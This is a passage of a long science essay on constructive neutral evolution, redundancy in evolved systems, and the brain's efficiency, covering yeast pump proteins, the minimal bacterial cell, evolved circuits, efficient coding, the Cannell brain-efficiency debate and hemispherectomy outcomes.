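In 2012 Finnigan, Hanson-Smith and colleagues, in *Evolution of increased complexity in a molecular machine*, worked out how the third protein came to be needed. Vma3 and Vma11 descend from a single gene that a cell accidentally copied more than about 800 million years ago. The team compared 139 present-day members of the protein family to infer the ancestral gene's sequence, then made the gene in the laboratory and put it into yeast. Yeast without a working pump can't grow in a medium with a lot of calcium chloride, so growth showed whether the ancient protein could restore the pump.

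The ancestral protein could replace either Vma3 or Vma11, and could partly replace both at once. Together with a reconstructed ancestor of Vma16, it restored growth in yeast that lacked all three modern proteins. So the older ring, made of only two kinds of protein, could work in a modern cell.

Fungi now need three kinds of protein in the ring because of how the proteins fit together. The ring contains one Vma16, which has a neighbour on each side. Finnigan and colleagues fused the ancestral protein to one side or the other of Vma16 and found that it worked in both positions. Its early descendants, the ancestors of modern Vma3 and Vma11, each worked on only one side, and those sides were opposite, so neither could complete the ring without the other.

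The two lines of descent had accumulated 25 and 31 changes to the protein's sequence, but one change from each line was enough to impair the ancestral protein. A change from one line left it unable to do the job of Vma3, and a change from the other greatly reduced its ability to do the job of Vma11. The team found no new ability that either change gave the ring.

Finnigan and colleagues drew the ring with six proteins, whereas Muñoz-Gómez, Bilolikar and colleagues count ten in *Constructive Neutral Evolution 20 Years Later* (2021). This doesn't affect the argument, which concerns only the neighbours of Vma16. More seriously, growth on a laboratory plate can't reveal a 0.01 per cent advantage, which would matter to selection in a large fungal population. So the experiments show that the third protein could become entrenched without a useful new function, but they can't exclude a small benefit.

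The same ring has become more complex in other organisms. *Recurrent sequence evolution after independent gene duplication* found at least eight further cases where the gene had duplicated and the copies had diverged in a similar way, in lineages including flatworms, ciliates and the gut parasite *Giardia*. The most consistent changes were on the surfaces where neighbouring proteins touch. We would expect this pattern if such losses happen easily. But the study also argues that neutral change is a less likely explanation when a pattern recurs in more lineages, so the specialised copies may be of some use.

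Després and colleagues tested how easily two copies of a yeast enzyme, Fcy1, can become dependent on each other, in an experiment described in *Constructive neutral evolution of homodimer to heterodimer transition* (Chou, Houghton and colleagues, 2024). Fcy1 works as a pair of identical proteins. The researchers made nearly every possible version with a single altered amino acid, picked out those that no longer worked, and combined these two at a time in yeast cells. At least 207 combinations worked. In one, the first protein has a defective active site, while the second has an intact one but disables the site of whatever protein it pairs with. A mixed pair therefore has one working site, while a pair of either kind alone has none. A cell with such a combination grows no better than one with the original enzyme, yet can't lose either copy.

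Yeasts have duplicated this gene several times in nature, but the copies have not become dependent in this way in any known yeast. Chou and colleagues suggest that laboratory experiments may miss disadvantages or barriers. The fact that entrenchment can happen easily therefore doesn't prove that it happens often in evolution.

### Proteins that can no longer work alone

Many proteins work in pairs or larger groups, and biologists usually assume they do so because the grouping is useful. UChicago Medicine's *A simple rule drives the evolution of useless complexity* (2020) describes how a team led by Georg Hochberg and Joseph Thornton tested this assumption. They reconstructed ancient versions of the steroid hormone receptors, proteins that respond to hormones such as oestrogen. The ancient receptors formed pairs but worked just as well unpaired, and some of their descendants have kept pairing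 for 450 million years.

Proteins fold with their oily parts inside, away from water. A mutation that puts an oily amino acid on the surface of a single protein tends to make it unstable or sticky, so selection removes it. Where two proteins touch, however, water can't reach the surface, and the same mutation does no harm. Such mutations accumulate there because random changes to DNA often produce oily amino acids. If the proteins then separated, the oily patch would be exposed to water and the protein would clump or misfold. Researchers have called this a hydrophobic (water-repelling) ratchet.

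The team also examined hundreds of protein pairs in a structure database and found that most of the contact surfaces had become too oily for the proteins to separate safely. Harm from separating two proteins is therefore poor evidence that pairing ever gave an advantage. This doesn't mean that most pairs are useless, since the ratchet also entrenches useful ones.

The same family of processes can also produce something valuable, and haemoglobin is an example. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues report that, in reconstructions of its ancestors, the step from single proteins to pairs appeared to be neutral. The next step, which joined those pairs into groups of four, immediately helped the protein to take up and release oxygen.

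### How much does constructive neutral evolution explain?

Supporters have proposed constructive neutral evolution as an explanation for much of the cell's machinery, including the ribosome and the spliceosome, which cuts introns out of RNA. Muñoz-Gómez and colleagues themselves call most of these examples speculative and note that the theory is still largely verbal, without the mathematics needed for firm predictions. Speijer's critique, *Does constructive neutral evolution play an important role*, argues that the extended theory has major conceptual problems and dismisses explanations by selection too easily.

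The history of the spliceosome partly supports both sides. The spliceosome contains five small RNAs and over a hundred proteins, and it descends from introns that cut themselves out. Vosseberg and Snel (2017), in *Domestication of self-splicing introns during eukaryogenesis*, conclude that selection played some part but neutral evolution produced most of the complexity. Lineages with compact genomes later simplified their spliceosomes, so entrenched parts are hard but not impossible to lose. A lineage that loses most of its introns needs less splicing and can then shed some of the machinery.

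### Can behaviour become needlessly complicated?

Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit extend the theory from molecules to behaviour. Their main example is the egg-laying ritual of stingless bees. In one species, workers bow to the queen, tremble, and dash in and out of a new brood cell while she taps them. They fill the cell with food and one lays an egg, which the queen eats before she lays her own. Related species have different rituals, some with pushing or grasping, but all seem to achieve much the same thing.

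Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit suggest that the ritual began with a worker touching the queen with its antennae to signal that a cell was ready, which made her strongly inclined to lay. A mutation might later have made workers dart at her too. Bees usually dart in aggression, so this could have started a fight, but a queen already set on laying would have ignored it. The mutation would have been harmless and could have spread by drift.

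This example is weaker than the molecular ones because darting, though complicated, is still unnecessary. If the story is right, darting has made the touch of the antennae more important, but queens often lay successfully among workers of another species, which have a different ritual.

Burying beetles, which raise their young on a buried carcass, are a better case. In *Nicrophorus orbicollis*, larvae generally die without fluid from their parents' mouths, even when researchers give them liquefied meat, though larvae of some related species can feed themselves. Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit propose that parents originally stayed to guard the brood and accidentally leaked digestive fluid onto the meat. They suggest that the fluid masked mutations that weakened the larvae's ability to feed themselves, so the larvae came to depend on it. But selection could have produced the same dependence if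 larvae that put fewer resources into jaws or enzymes grew faster.

Catherall‐Ostler and Dixit also raise the objections that whole behaviours use more energy than a chance contact between two proteins, so few of them may be neutral, and that a single mutation is less likely to produce a behaviour than such a contact. They reply that single genes do sometimes affect behaviour strongly, and that many small mutations could have the same effect as one large one. As evidence, they cite 13 comparisons of animal signals such as frog calls and birdsong. In 7 of them, a model without selection explained differences between species better than any model based on ecology or social life, which supports a role for drift. But drift can make a song longer or shorter without making any part of it indispensable, so the comparisons do not test for entrenchment.

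### Redundancy and degeneracy

Removing a part may also do no harm because the system is redundant, like a body with two kidneys, or because it is degenerate, meaning that different parts or settings can produce the same result. For example, the inner ear, the eyes and the sense of pressure in the feet have little in common, but all help a person balance, so a person can stand with eyes shut.

This difference affects what we can learn by removing a part. Someone who loses a kidney has another that does the same job. After losing their sight, a person can still balance but loses everything else that eyes do, so a test of balance alone would make the eyes look unnecessary. Similarly, a patient's recovery of an ability after a brain injury doesn't show that the lost tissue did nothing.

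Degeneracy can also lie in the settings of a system whose parts stay the same. A cluster of about 30 nerve cells in lobsters and crabs, the stomatogastric ganglion, drives the muscles of the stomach. One of its rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, has groups of cells firing one after another in a fixed order, about once a second. In 2004 Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder simulated a simplified version with three model cells. They made five or six versions of each cell and gave each of the seven connections five or six possible strengths. Every combination together came to

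(5 × 5 × 6) × (5⁴ × 6³) = 20,250,000 circuits

About 20 per cent of the circuits produced the right kind of rhythm. Prinz and colleagues then applied a stricter test, with limits taken from recordings of living lobsters. About 2 per cent of all the circuits, or more than 400,000, passed. Some of these had very different cells and connections but nearly identical rhythms.

The percentages depend on the range of settings the team chose to try, so they don't measure how easily the rhythm would evolve. But they show that nobody can infer the settings from the rhythm. They also show that the circuit may not need a connection to have one particular strength, although not every strength will work. Whether a connection is too strong depends on the other settings. For the same reason, averaging the properties of several working nerve cells can produce a model cell that behaves like none of them.

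Living crabs with similar rhythms can also differ severalfold in how active the genes for their nerve cells' ion channels are. These differences can matter in unusual conditions. When researchers heat the ganglion well above normal temperatures, the rhythm breaks down in different ways in different crabs. An engineer might therefore be wrong to ignore differences between circuits with the same output, because they could determine which circuits keep working in the heat.

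### Waste, insurance and room to evolve

A spare part isn't waste if it takes over when the main part fails, but selection can maintain such a backup only if failures are common enough. Suppose the main part fails in a fraction f of animals, and without a backup these animals die before breeding. Losing the backup then lowers fitness by f. In a population with an effective size of 10,000, selection will reliably preserve a backup for a part that fails in one animal in a thousand. If the part fails in one in a million, mutations that destroy the backup will spread almost as often as neutral ones.

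So a backup that has lasted for many millions of years probably either covers fairly common failures or has another job. Degenerate parts often have another job, which may be why they last when exact copies decay.

Spare parts might also leave more room for evolutionary change, as the geneticist Susumu Ohno proposed in 1970 for the copied genes that Jacob described. *A direct experimental test of Ohno's hypothesis* reports an experiment in which populations of the bacterium *E. coli*, carrying one or two copies of a gene for a fluorescent protein, went through rounds of mutation and selection. The populations with two copies tolerated mutations better, became more varied and acquired useful combinations of mutations earlier. But their fluorescence did not improve faster, possibly because one copy soon stopped working.

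These cases are easy to confuse, and Kim gives an example from neuroscience. Barlow first proposed that nerve cells represent the world efficiently, and decades later argued that redundancy is also crucial to an efficient nervous system. He credited natural selection for both. Kim replies that one can always describe a redundant code as robust, and that drift may explain it better. The reply is fair, but we shouldn't assume drift by default either. To find out, one would have to disturb the system and see whether the redundancy protects it.

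### Removing half the genes of a bacterium

The most thorough attempt to remove unnecessary parts from an organism has been in a bacterium. Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute began with a cell whose synthetic genome, copied from the goat parasite *Mycoplasma mycoides*, had 901 genes. In 2016 they announced a version with 473. The cell could live and divide in a rich laboratory broth without nearly half of its genes, even though mycoplasmas had already lost many genes in becoming parasites.

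The team could not pick out the unnecessary genes in advance. Its first design, based on existing knowledge of what a cell needs, failed to produce a living cell. The researchers then inserted bits of DNA at random to disrupt genes and recorded which cells survived. These results were also misleading at first, because the cell had two genes for some essential jobs and could lose either but not both. Other genes were not essential for life, but cells without them grew badly, so the team had to keep some of them to get a cell that grew at a practical rate.

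Even so, the minimal cell took about three hours to double in number, compared with about one for its parent, and it grew into irregular shapes. Researchers later restored a regular shape by putting back 19 genes, seven of which turned out to be necessary for it. When the minimal cell was first made, nobody knew exactly what 149 of its 473 genes did, so a gene's lack of a known function didn't show that the cell could do without it.

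In 2023 a team at Indiana University reported evolving a slightly larger version of the minimal cell for 2,000 generations. Removing the genes had cut its fitness by more than half, but it regained all of the lost fitness without getting the genes back. Its fitness rose 39 per cent faster than that of the parent, which evolved alongside it. The parent's cells grew 80 per cent larger, while the minimal cells stayed the same size.

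This is good evidence that many parts are removable, and it shows that removal works better when the remaining parts can adjust. Experiments on yeast support both points. *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories* describes earlier work in which yeast quickly made up for a deleted gene through mutations elsewhere, often by disabling another gene. But the paper found little sign that a deleted gene's known interactions shaped how the two strains it studied evolved. None of these experiments shows how the stripped-down organisms would do outside the laboratory. In a goat, where it would have to evade an immune system, the minimal cell would probably need some of the genes it lost.

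### Cells with no connection to the output

Adrian Thompson, an engineer at the University of Sussex, carried out a similar test in 1996 on an electronic circuit that nobody had designed. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone, on a chip whose cells a computer could rewire. It could use a square of 100 cells but had no clock, the steady pulse that normally keeps digital circuits in step. Thompson began with 50 random configurations, scored each on the real chip, and bred new ones from the best, adding random changes. After several thousand generations, the circuit told the tones apart almost perfectly.

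Thompson then looked for cells that the circuit could do without. He held cells one by one at a constant value, and kept each one there if performance didn't suffer. About two-thirds of the 100 cells were superfluous by this test. Some of the rest had no path of wires to the output, yet the circuit did worse when he held them constant. They probably affected their neighbours through the power supply or through electromagnetic coupling, which designers of digital chips try to prevent.

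The design also depended on the particular piece of silicon. It did worse when Thompson loaded it into another part of the same chip, though further evolution soon repaired it. The design worked only within a range of about ten degrees Celsius.

Most of the cells were surplus, as step 3 predicts, but an engineer who had used the wiring diagram to decide what to remove would have discarded some that mattered. The only way to find out which cells mattered was to hold them fixed and measure the result. A tone detector doesn't need such cells, though. An engineer can build one with a clock and a counter, and it will work on any chip of the same type.

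### What this does to step 3

Step 3 is true of many evolved systems, if "unnecessary" means that the organism could lose some parts. The bacterium used to make the minimal cell could lose nearly half its genes, and Thompson's circuit could lose about two-thirds of its cells. But neither result justifies inferring that a part is removable because it arose by accident or because no one can see what it does. Vma11 came from an accidental copy, but the fungus's pump doesn't work without it, and a fungus without a working pump dies or sickens. Some of the bacterium's genes were dispensable even though their functions were well understood.

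An explanation of an organism has to include the parts that became indispensable by accident, but a new design may not need them. A biologist explaining how a yeast cell acidifies its compartments has to include Vma11, because the yeast's ring doesn't work without it. Someone designing a new ring could use two kinds of protein, as animals do. The accident that produced Vma11 is a good reason to suspect that a new design doesn't need it.

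The designer still can't get the simpler ring just by deleting Vma11 from a yeast cell, because Vma3 also has to be restored to its older form. Similarly, one can't simplify a stomatogastric circuit by resetting one connection without regard to the others. Where parts have come to depend on each other, leaving one out means redesigning its neighbours, which requires knowing what those neighbours do.

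## How efficient is the brain?

The brain evolved, so step 3 of the argument predicts that it contains inefficient or unnecessary parts. The earlier energy estimate suggests that selection would remove any large piece of useless tissue, but the remaining tissue might still work badly. Researchers who compare nerve cells with a theoretical optimum often find a close match. Others look at how people remember and reason, or at how slow and unreliable nerve cells are, and conclude that the brain is a clumsy improvisation.

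### Efficient coding

In 1961 the neuroscientist Horace Barlow proposed that the relays between the sense organs and the brain recode signals so that a few nerve impulses, or spikes, can represent the animal's natural surroundings. Neuroscientists call this the efficient coding hypothesis. Spikes use a lot of energy, and the fibres that carry them, called axons, take up space. According to *Efficient Temporal Coding in the Early Visual System*, the human eye has about 100 million light receptors, but only about a million axons leave it through the optic nerve.

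Atick (1992), in *Could information theory provide an ecological theory of sensory processing?*, measures the inefficiency of a code by its redundancy:

R = 1 − H/C

H is the average information a symbol carries, and C is the most it could carry. Written English uses 27 symbols (the letters and the space), so C is log₂ 27, or about 4.75 bits. The mathematician Claude Shannon estimated H at about 1.4 bits, which makes English about 70 per cent redundant. Unequal use of the letters accounts for only about 15 percentage points of this. The rest arises because letters help predict each other. For example, a T makes the letter H more likely to come next.

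Engineers who studied television pictures in the 1950s found that the redundancy of natural images can exceed 90 per cent, because neighbouring points usually have similar brightness. If the eye passed on every receptor's signal unchanged, most of its spikes would signal things the brain could have predicted. Atick notes that a good code should still keep some redundancy, because redundancy helps distinguish signal from noise.

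### A fly's response to contrast

*A Simple Coding Procedure Enhances a Neuron's Information Capacity* (Laughlin, 1981) reports one of the clearest tests of the hypothesis. Laughlin studied cells in the fly's eye that receive signals directly from the light receptors. The voltage of these cells changes with contrast, which is how much brighter or darker a point is than its background. Because the voltage has a fixed range and noise blurs nearby values, each cell has a limited number of distinguishable responses.

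The quantity to maximise is the information that the response carries about the contrast. If the noise is the same throughout the range, the cell conveys the most information when it uses every response equally often. Suppose that a cell has four distinguishable responses, and that they occur 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the time. The information per response is

H = −Σ p·log₂ p = 1.47 bits

If each response occurred 25 per cent of the time, H would be 2 bits, the maximum for four responses.

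For a smooth response curve, let p(s) be how often the contrast s occurs in nature, and let the response f(s) run from 0 to R. The cell uses its range evenly if

f(s) = R · ∫ p(s′) ds′

where the integral runs from the lowest contrast up to s. In words, if 70 per cent of natural contrasts are below a certain value, the response to that value should be 70 per cent of the maximum. The curve should therefore be steep where contrasts are common and nearly flat where they are rare.

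Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes, then recorded the cells' responses to sudden changes in contrast. The response curve approximately matched the cumulative distribution of the natural contrasts. The match is impressive because the predicted curve's shape came from the scenes alone, so Laughlin could not have adjusted it to fit the cells.

The result has limits. The theory treats all contrasts as equally important, although a small dark spot might be a predator. The distribution of contrasts also changes when a fly leaves a wood for an open field, so an efficient code has to adapt, as *Context dependent adaptation in a neural computation* (2025) emphasises. And the theory is about how well a cell uses its range of voltages, not how little energy it uses.

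### Retinas, cortex and wiring

Researchers have looked in the visual cortex for sparse codes, in which only a few cells are active at a time. Kim describes computer programs that search for the sparsest way to represent natural images and arrive at small, tilted, stripe-like patterns. Many cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond best to such patterns. Similar programs trained on sound produce filters that closely resemble those measured in hearing systems, but only if the sounds are natural.

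Retinal cells also fit together precisely. Each output cell of the retina responds to light in a small patch of the scene, called its receptive field. Gauthier, Field and colleagues (2009), in *Receptive Fields in Primate Retina Are Coordinated to Sample Visual Space*, mapped hundreds of these fields at once and found that the irregular shapes of neighbouring fields interlocked. When they rotated the fields on a computer by as little as 15 degrees, coverage became less even.

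Recent measurements are less favourable to efficient coding. Natural images vary much more in brightness over long distances than over short ones, and an efficient retina should even out this difference, a process called whitening. It could do this if light in a ring around the centre of each cell's receptive field opposed the response to light in the centre. *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli* (Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) compared how 172 retinal cells from marmosets responded to random noise and to natural films. The opposing ring was stronger for the films in all four groups of cells, as the theory predicts, but it contributed significantly to whitening in only one. *Nonlinear receptive fields evoke redundant retinal coding of natural scenes* (Karamanlis, Khani and colleagues, 2024) also found that some of the retina's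 output is redundant.

The optimum can also depend on the assumptions. *Inter-mosaic coordination of retinal receptive fields* (Roy, Jun and colleagues, 2021) used efficient coding to predict how the grid of cells that signal increases in light should sit relative to the grid that signals decreases. Later, *Scene statistics and noise determine the relative arrangement of receptive field mosaics* (Jun, Field and Pearson, 2021) showed that the best arrangement depends on how noisy the cells are and on the statistics of the images. A match between the predicted and observed arrangements is therefore convincing only if someone has measured the noise independently.

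Wiring is another test, because longer axons use more space and energy. In the 1990s Christopher Cherniak compared all 39,916,800 possible orders of 11 nerve-cell clusters along the body of the worm *C. elegans* and found that the worm's own order needed the least wire. *Efficiency in neural information processing* (Knuutila, 2012) reviews this and other evidence and concludes that brains are close to optimal at several scales.

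That conclusion is too strong for individual cells. In 2006 Marcus Kaiser and Claus Hilgetag calculated that rearranging the worm's nerve cells could shorten its wiring by 48 per cent, and that rearranging 95 areas of the macaque cortex could save 32 per cent. But brains have some long connections that let signals cross in few steps. When Kaiser and Hilgetag rebuilt the networks using only the shortest connections, signals had to pass through more cells on the way, so the extra wire probably makes communication faster.

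In *Principles of Neural Design* (2015), Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin try to reverse-engineer the brain from its physical constraints, and they make a general case that it is efficient. They argue that brains save energy and space by sending only the information that is needed, at the lowest acceptable rate. A higher spike rate needs a thicker axon, and each spike tends to carry less information as the rate rises, so many thin axons firing slowly can carry the same number of bits with less energy than a few thick ones firing quickly.

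### The case for a clumsy brain

The psychologist Gary Marcus took the opposite view in *Kluge* (2008), named after the engineers' word for a clumsy fix that works. He argued that evolution produces such fixes, and cited human memory, belief and decision-making as examples. In *The Accidental Mind* (2007), the neuroscientist David Linden described neurons as slow, leaky and unreliable, and argued that people can think only because the brain has so many of them.

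The fastest human axons carry signals at about 100 metres per second, and many in the cortex carry them at less than one. In an axon without insulation, speed rises with the square root of the diameter. To double its speed, such an axon must be four times as wide, which gives it 16 times the volume for the same length. A brain with much faster axons would therefore need to be much larger or have far fewer axons.

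Some axons are much less efficient than others. Squid escape predators using an axon about half a millimetre wide, which conducts at roughly 25 metres per second. Vertebrates reach the same speed with an axon about four micrometres wide, because they wrap it in a fatty insulator called myelin. The squid's axon has about 15,000 times the cross-section. It may be the best a squid can do without myelin, but an engineer who could use myelin would not choose it.

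**Unreliable synapses.** At many synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, more than half of the arriving spikes fail to release any transmitter. William Levy and Robert Baxter argued in 2002 that these failures save energy. Suppose about 400 spikes reach a cell in some interval, and the number varies randomly by about 20 (its square root). The cell can distinguish roughly 400/20 = 20 levels of input, or about 4.3 bits. If three-quarters of the spikes fail, about 100 get through, varying by about 10, so the cell can distinguish 10 levels, or 3.3 bits. The cell loses one bit, but the synapses use only a quarter of the energy, so it receives about three times as much information per unit of that energy.

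The overall saving is smaller, because spikes that fail at a synapse still use energy getting there. But synapses between nerves and muscles almost never fail in a healthy animal, so the failures elsewhere are probably a worthwhile tradeoff rather than a defect that evolution couldn't fix. More generally, Laughlin says in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that information, noise and energy are "inextricably linked".

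A computer can retrieve an item exactly from its address, whereas people retrieve memories by association, remember recent things better than old ones, and mix up similar events. Favouring recent memories is useful because recently used information is more likely to be needed again. In 1991 John Anderson and Lael Schooler counted how often words recurred in newspaper headlines, speech to children and Anderson's own email. The longer a word had gone unused, the less likely it was to appear again, and this likelihood fell in much the same way as people's memory does.

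Anderson and Schooler's result doesn't explain why a witness can come to remember a detail that a questioner only suggested. Marcus pointed out that internet search engines combine retrieval by cues with exact storage, so searching by association doesn't have to produce the brain's errors. Human memory is therefore inefficient by the standard of an engineer starting from scratch. But nobody has shown that nerve cells could combine the two without using more energy or space.

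### Energy use compared with chips and physical limits

Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that a computer that erases one bit of information must release at least

E = kT·ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* (2022), a long online essay, that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the relevant limit, given its size. The brain has about 200 trillion synapses, and Cannell estimated that each one acts about once every two seconds, which comes to 10¹⁴ operations per second. He treated each operation as a multiplication with a precision of up to eight bits, in which the strength of a signal represents a number. Keeping noise low enough for this takes about 100,000 charged particles, each with about a tenth of an electronvolt of energy. Together,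 the multiplications would need between 0.1 and 1 watt. Cannell added about a watt for sending signals along axons and compared the total with a brain that runs on about 10 watts. (Many estimates are closer to 20.)

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied that physics doesn't require any of this. A digital multiplication of two eight-bit numbers needs to erase only about 16 bits, so its minimum energy is nearly 20,000 times lower than Cannell's figure. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data without using any. Cannell answered that his claim concerned only conventional computers, which, like brains, lose the energy of each signal as heat. He accepted that he should have stated this qualification every time.

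The physicist Steven Byrnes objected in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* that ordinary wires use far more energy than physics requires. A transistor needs about half a volt to switch reliably, but a wire could carry a readable signal at less than a thousandth of a volt. Chips use the higher voltage for both because that is easier to build. Since energy use rises with the square of the voltage, the wires use about a million times more energy than they need to. Byrnes doubted that manufacturers would fix this soon, because it would take a new kind of switch or billions of tiny voltage converters.

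Another critic, spxtr, found a counterexample in a cable catalogue. A 100-metre coaxial cable can lose as little as 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre, while Cannell had given about 10 as the lower bound for wires. The cable saves energy by being more than two centimetres thick, which a brain doesn't have room for. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel ran a prize contest on the essay. *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* reports that Byrnes, DaemonicSigil, spxtr and Ege Erdil each won $150, and that Gietelink Oldenziel, who had been sympathetic to Cannell, became much more sceptical.

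The critics are right that the brain is far from the physical limit. At ten watts and 10¹⁴ operations per second, it uses 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, about two million times the Landauer limit for erasing 16 bits. The physicist David Wolpert also expects axons to be very far from the theoretical limit, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020). But chips are similarly far from the limit. University of Cambridge's *Typical Numerical Values* puts mainstream chips from 2016 to 2018 about a million times above it.

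In a direct comparison, the brain uses less energy per operation than chips, though its advantage has shrunk. Cannell estimated that a 2021 graphics chip used about 30 times as much power as a brain for a similar number of operations. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second on 700 watts, or about 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. This is only three or four times Cannell's figure for the brain. The comparison is rough, because a synapse may perform the equivalent of several operations and chips use a lot of additional energy to fetch data from memory.

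### Speed

Chips switch about a million times faster than neurons fire. Cannell argued that the brain is slow to save energy, since a circuit of a given size uses power in proportion to how often it operates. He estimated that a brain running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts.

People can recognise a complex scene in 0.1 to 1 second. Each step of processing takes about ten milliseconds, so the brain does this in roughly a dozen to a hundred steps. Cannell inferred that its circuits use almost as few successive steps as possible. In the comments on *Brain Efficiency*, one reader replied that having so few steps could cause waste. A programmer who has only two clock cycles to calculate a sine must use an enormous table of stored answers, but one who has 200 cycles needs almost no memory. Some problems may have solutions that need far fewer operations in total but thousands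 of steps in sequence, which a brain is too slow to use. The brain could then use its slow components very well and still do a lot of work that a faster machine could skip.

People's output is also slow. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, while the senses take in at least a billion, a gap they regard as unexplained. An expert typist produces about ten characters a second, each worth about one bit. Dividing the brain's 20 watts by 10 bits per second gives 2 joules per bit, but this makes the brain look less efficient than it is, because it counts only what a person does and leaves out the work of seeing, balancing and deciding what not to do.

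### Size

Cannell thought the brain was probably about ten times wider than physics requires, partly because a smaller one would overheat. He calculated how hot a smaller brain's surface would have to get to radiate its heat away. As readers pointed out, this argument is weak because neither brains nor chips rely on radiation for cooling. About three-quarters of a litre of blood flows through an adult's brain each minute, and carrying off the brain's 20 watts of heat warms that blood by less than half a degree. Axons, blood vessels and supporting cells probably affect the brain's size more than heat does.

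### Learning from few examples

The brain's clearest advantage over AI models is that it learns language from much less data. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A 20-year-old has probably heard and read less than a billion words, so the model was trained on over 10,000 times as many. This comparison exaggerates the brain's advantage, because people also learn from sight, touch and action, and the model learned dozens of subjects and languages, more than any one person knows.

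Cannell found that the brain's lead over AI was much smaller in games. The program AlphaZero matched the best human Go players after about 40,000 games, roughly as many as Cannell thought a professional plays in ten years. But AlphaZero examined far more possible positions before each move than a person can, so it probably learned less from each one than a person does.

Cannell left out the efficiency of learned methods, such as long division, and conceded that the brain's circuits are probably inefficient at multiplying large numbers. Another reader noted that comparing brains with artificial neural networks can't rule out that both waste most of their operations. We also can't infer how many operations thinking needs from evidence that synapses use little energy per operation.

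### Can the claim of efficiency fail?

Kim complains that one can always call a redundant code robust. The same complaint applies to any claim that the brain is optimal, because researchers can defend the claim by changing the goal. For example, they can call a worm's wiring efficient because it is short or, where it is long, because it is quick to cross. Gould and Lewontin made a similar complaint about adaptive stories. Kim adds that historical explanations have the same weakness, since one can attribute any feature to some past accident.

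The objection applies to the general claim that the brain must be optimal for something, but not to particular predictions. Laughlin's curve could have failed to match the fly's responses, and the prediction that retinal cells whiten natural films did fail for most of the cells Vystrčilová and colleagues studied.

Kim proposes that how well selection refines a trait depends on the effective population size, N_e, and on how directly the trait affects behaviour. He puts N_e at 10,000 to 100,000 for vertebrates and 100,000 to a million for invertebrates. Selection acts on what an animal does, so genes and the settings of individual cells can drift as long as the behaviour stays the same. This would explain why the eye's outer parts and the senses often look efficient, while the lobster's stomach circuit can produce the same rhythm with many different settings.

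Kim's comparisons between species are weaker evidence. In *C. elegans*, a single nerve cell, RIA, has separate branches that track upward and downward bends of the head, whereas Kim describes typical vertebrate neurons as combining their inputs into one signal. He suggests that drift explains the vertebrates' less efficient design. But a worm with 302 neurons benefits more from having each one do several jobs, and the branches of many vertebrate neurons also process some inputs separately. Vertebrates and invertebrates also differ in so many ways that one comparison can't isolate the effect of population size.

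Energy use is another problem for Kim's account. A change in a cell's settings that doesn't affect behaviour can still make the cell use more energy, and then the animal has to eat more. So drift should more easily produce variety among settings that use similar amounts of energy than settings that waste it.

In a fair test, researchers would specify the goal before taking measurements. They could apply Laughlin's method to many pairs of closely related insects with similar eyes and habitats but different effective population sizes (N_e). Kim's account predicts that the species with the smaller N_e will usually match its surroundings less well, and that the difference will be greater for traits further from behaviour.

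A second test would measure drift directly by breeding worms or flies for many generations from one or two parents at a time, so that selection has little effect, and measuring how fast mutations make the lines differ in some trait. If the variance between lines grows by v per generation, drift alone should eventually produce a variance of about v·t between isolated wild populations after t generations, whatever the population size. On Kim's account, the settings of single cells should vary by about that much, while the behaviour they produce should vary much less. A trait that varies little isn't necessarily efficient, however, because selection also preserves clumsy parts that the rest of the animal has come to depend on.

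## Which parts of a brain matter for intelligence?

According to step 5, some parts of the brain are unnecessary for intelligence. Even if that is true, we can't identify those parts from the evolutionary premises, because the brain may have come to depend on a part that arose by accident. Better evidence comes from people who lack large pieces of the brain, species that reason with very different brains, and models that leave out most of the biology.

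In the studies of people, "intelligence" usually means IQ. Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115.

### Living with one hemisphere

The two cerebral hemispheres make up most of the human brain. When a child has severe seizures that start in one of them and drugs don't help, surgeons sometimes remove that hemisphere or cut its connections to the rest of the brain. The operation, called a hemispherectomy, leaves the other hemisphere, the brainstem and the cerebellum in place.

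*The Cognitive Outcome of Hemispherectomy in 71 Children* (Pulsifer, Brandt and colleagues, 2004) reports the IQs of patients of Johns Hopkins Hospital an average of 5.4 years after surgery. Their IQs depended mostly on the disease behind the seizures. The 37 patients with Rasmussen's encephalitis, an inflammation that gradually destroys one hemisphere, averaged 73, and the seven with strokes or malformed blood vessels averaged 78. The 27 with cortical dysplasia, in which the cortex develops abnormally, sometimes on both sides, averaged only 37.

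The operation itself changed scores much less. Of the 53 patients with scores from before and after surgery, 34 ended up within 15 points of where they had started, 11 declined by more than that and eight improved by more than that. *The role of early immunotherapy in Rasmussen's encephalitis*, a 2026 review, reports that cognitive function was stable after surgery in 64 per cent of a later group of 44 patients.

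The surgeons removed hemispheres that disease had already damaged and whose seizures were disrupting the rest of the brain. The patients had probably lost much of what a healthy hemisphere would have contributed before surgery, which would explain why their scores were low before it. The results therefore don't show that a healthy hemisphere adds little.

Some people do much better. In *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021) studied four adults who had had the operation at ages from three months to 20 years. The three who had lost the right hemisphere had an average IQ of 94, with averages of 100 for verbal ability and 84 for perceptual reasoning. Four people with intact brains had an average IQ of 99. All four patients had finished high school. While they watched a short animated film, their remaining hemisphere showed the usual two networks, one for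 thinking about other people's beliefs and one for thinking about their pain or hunger.

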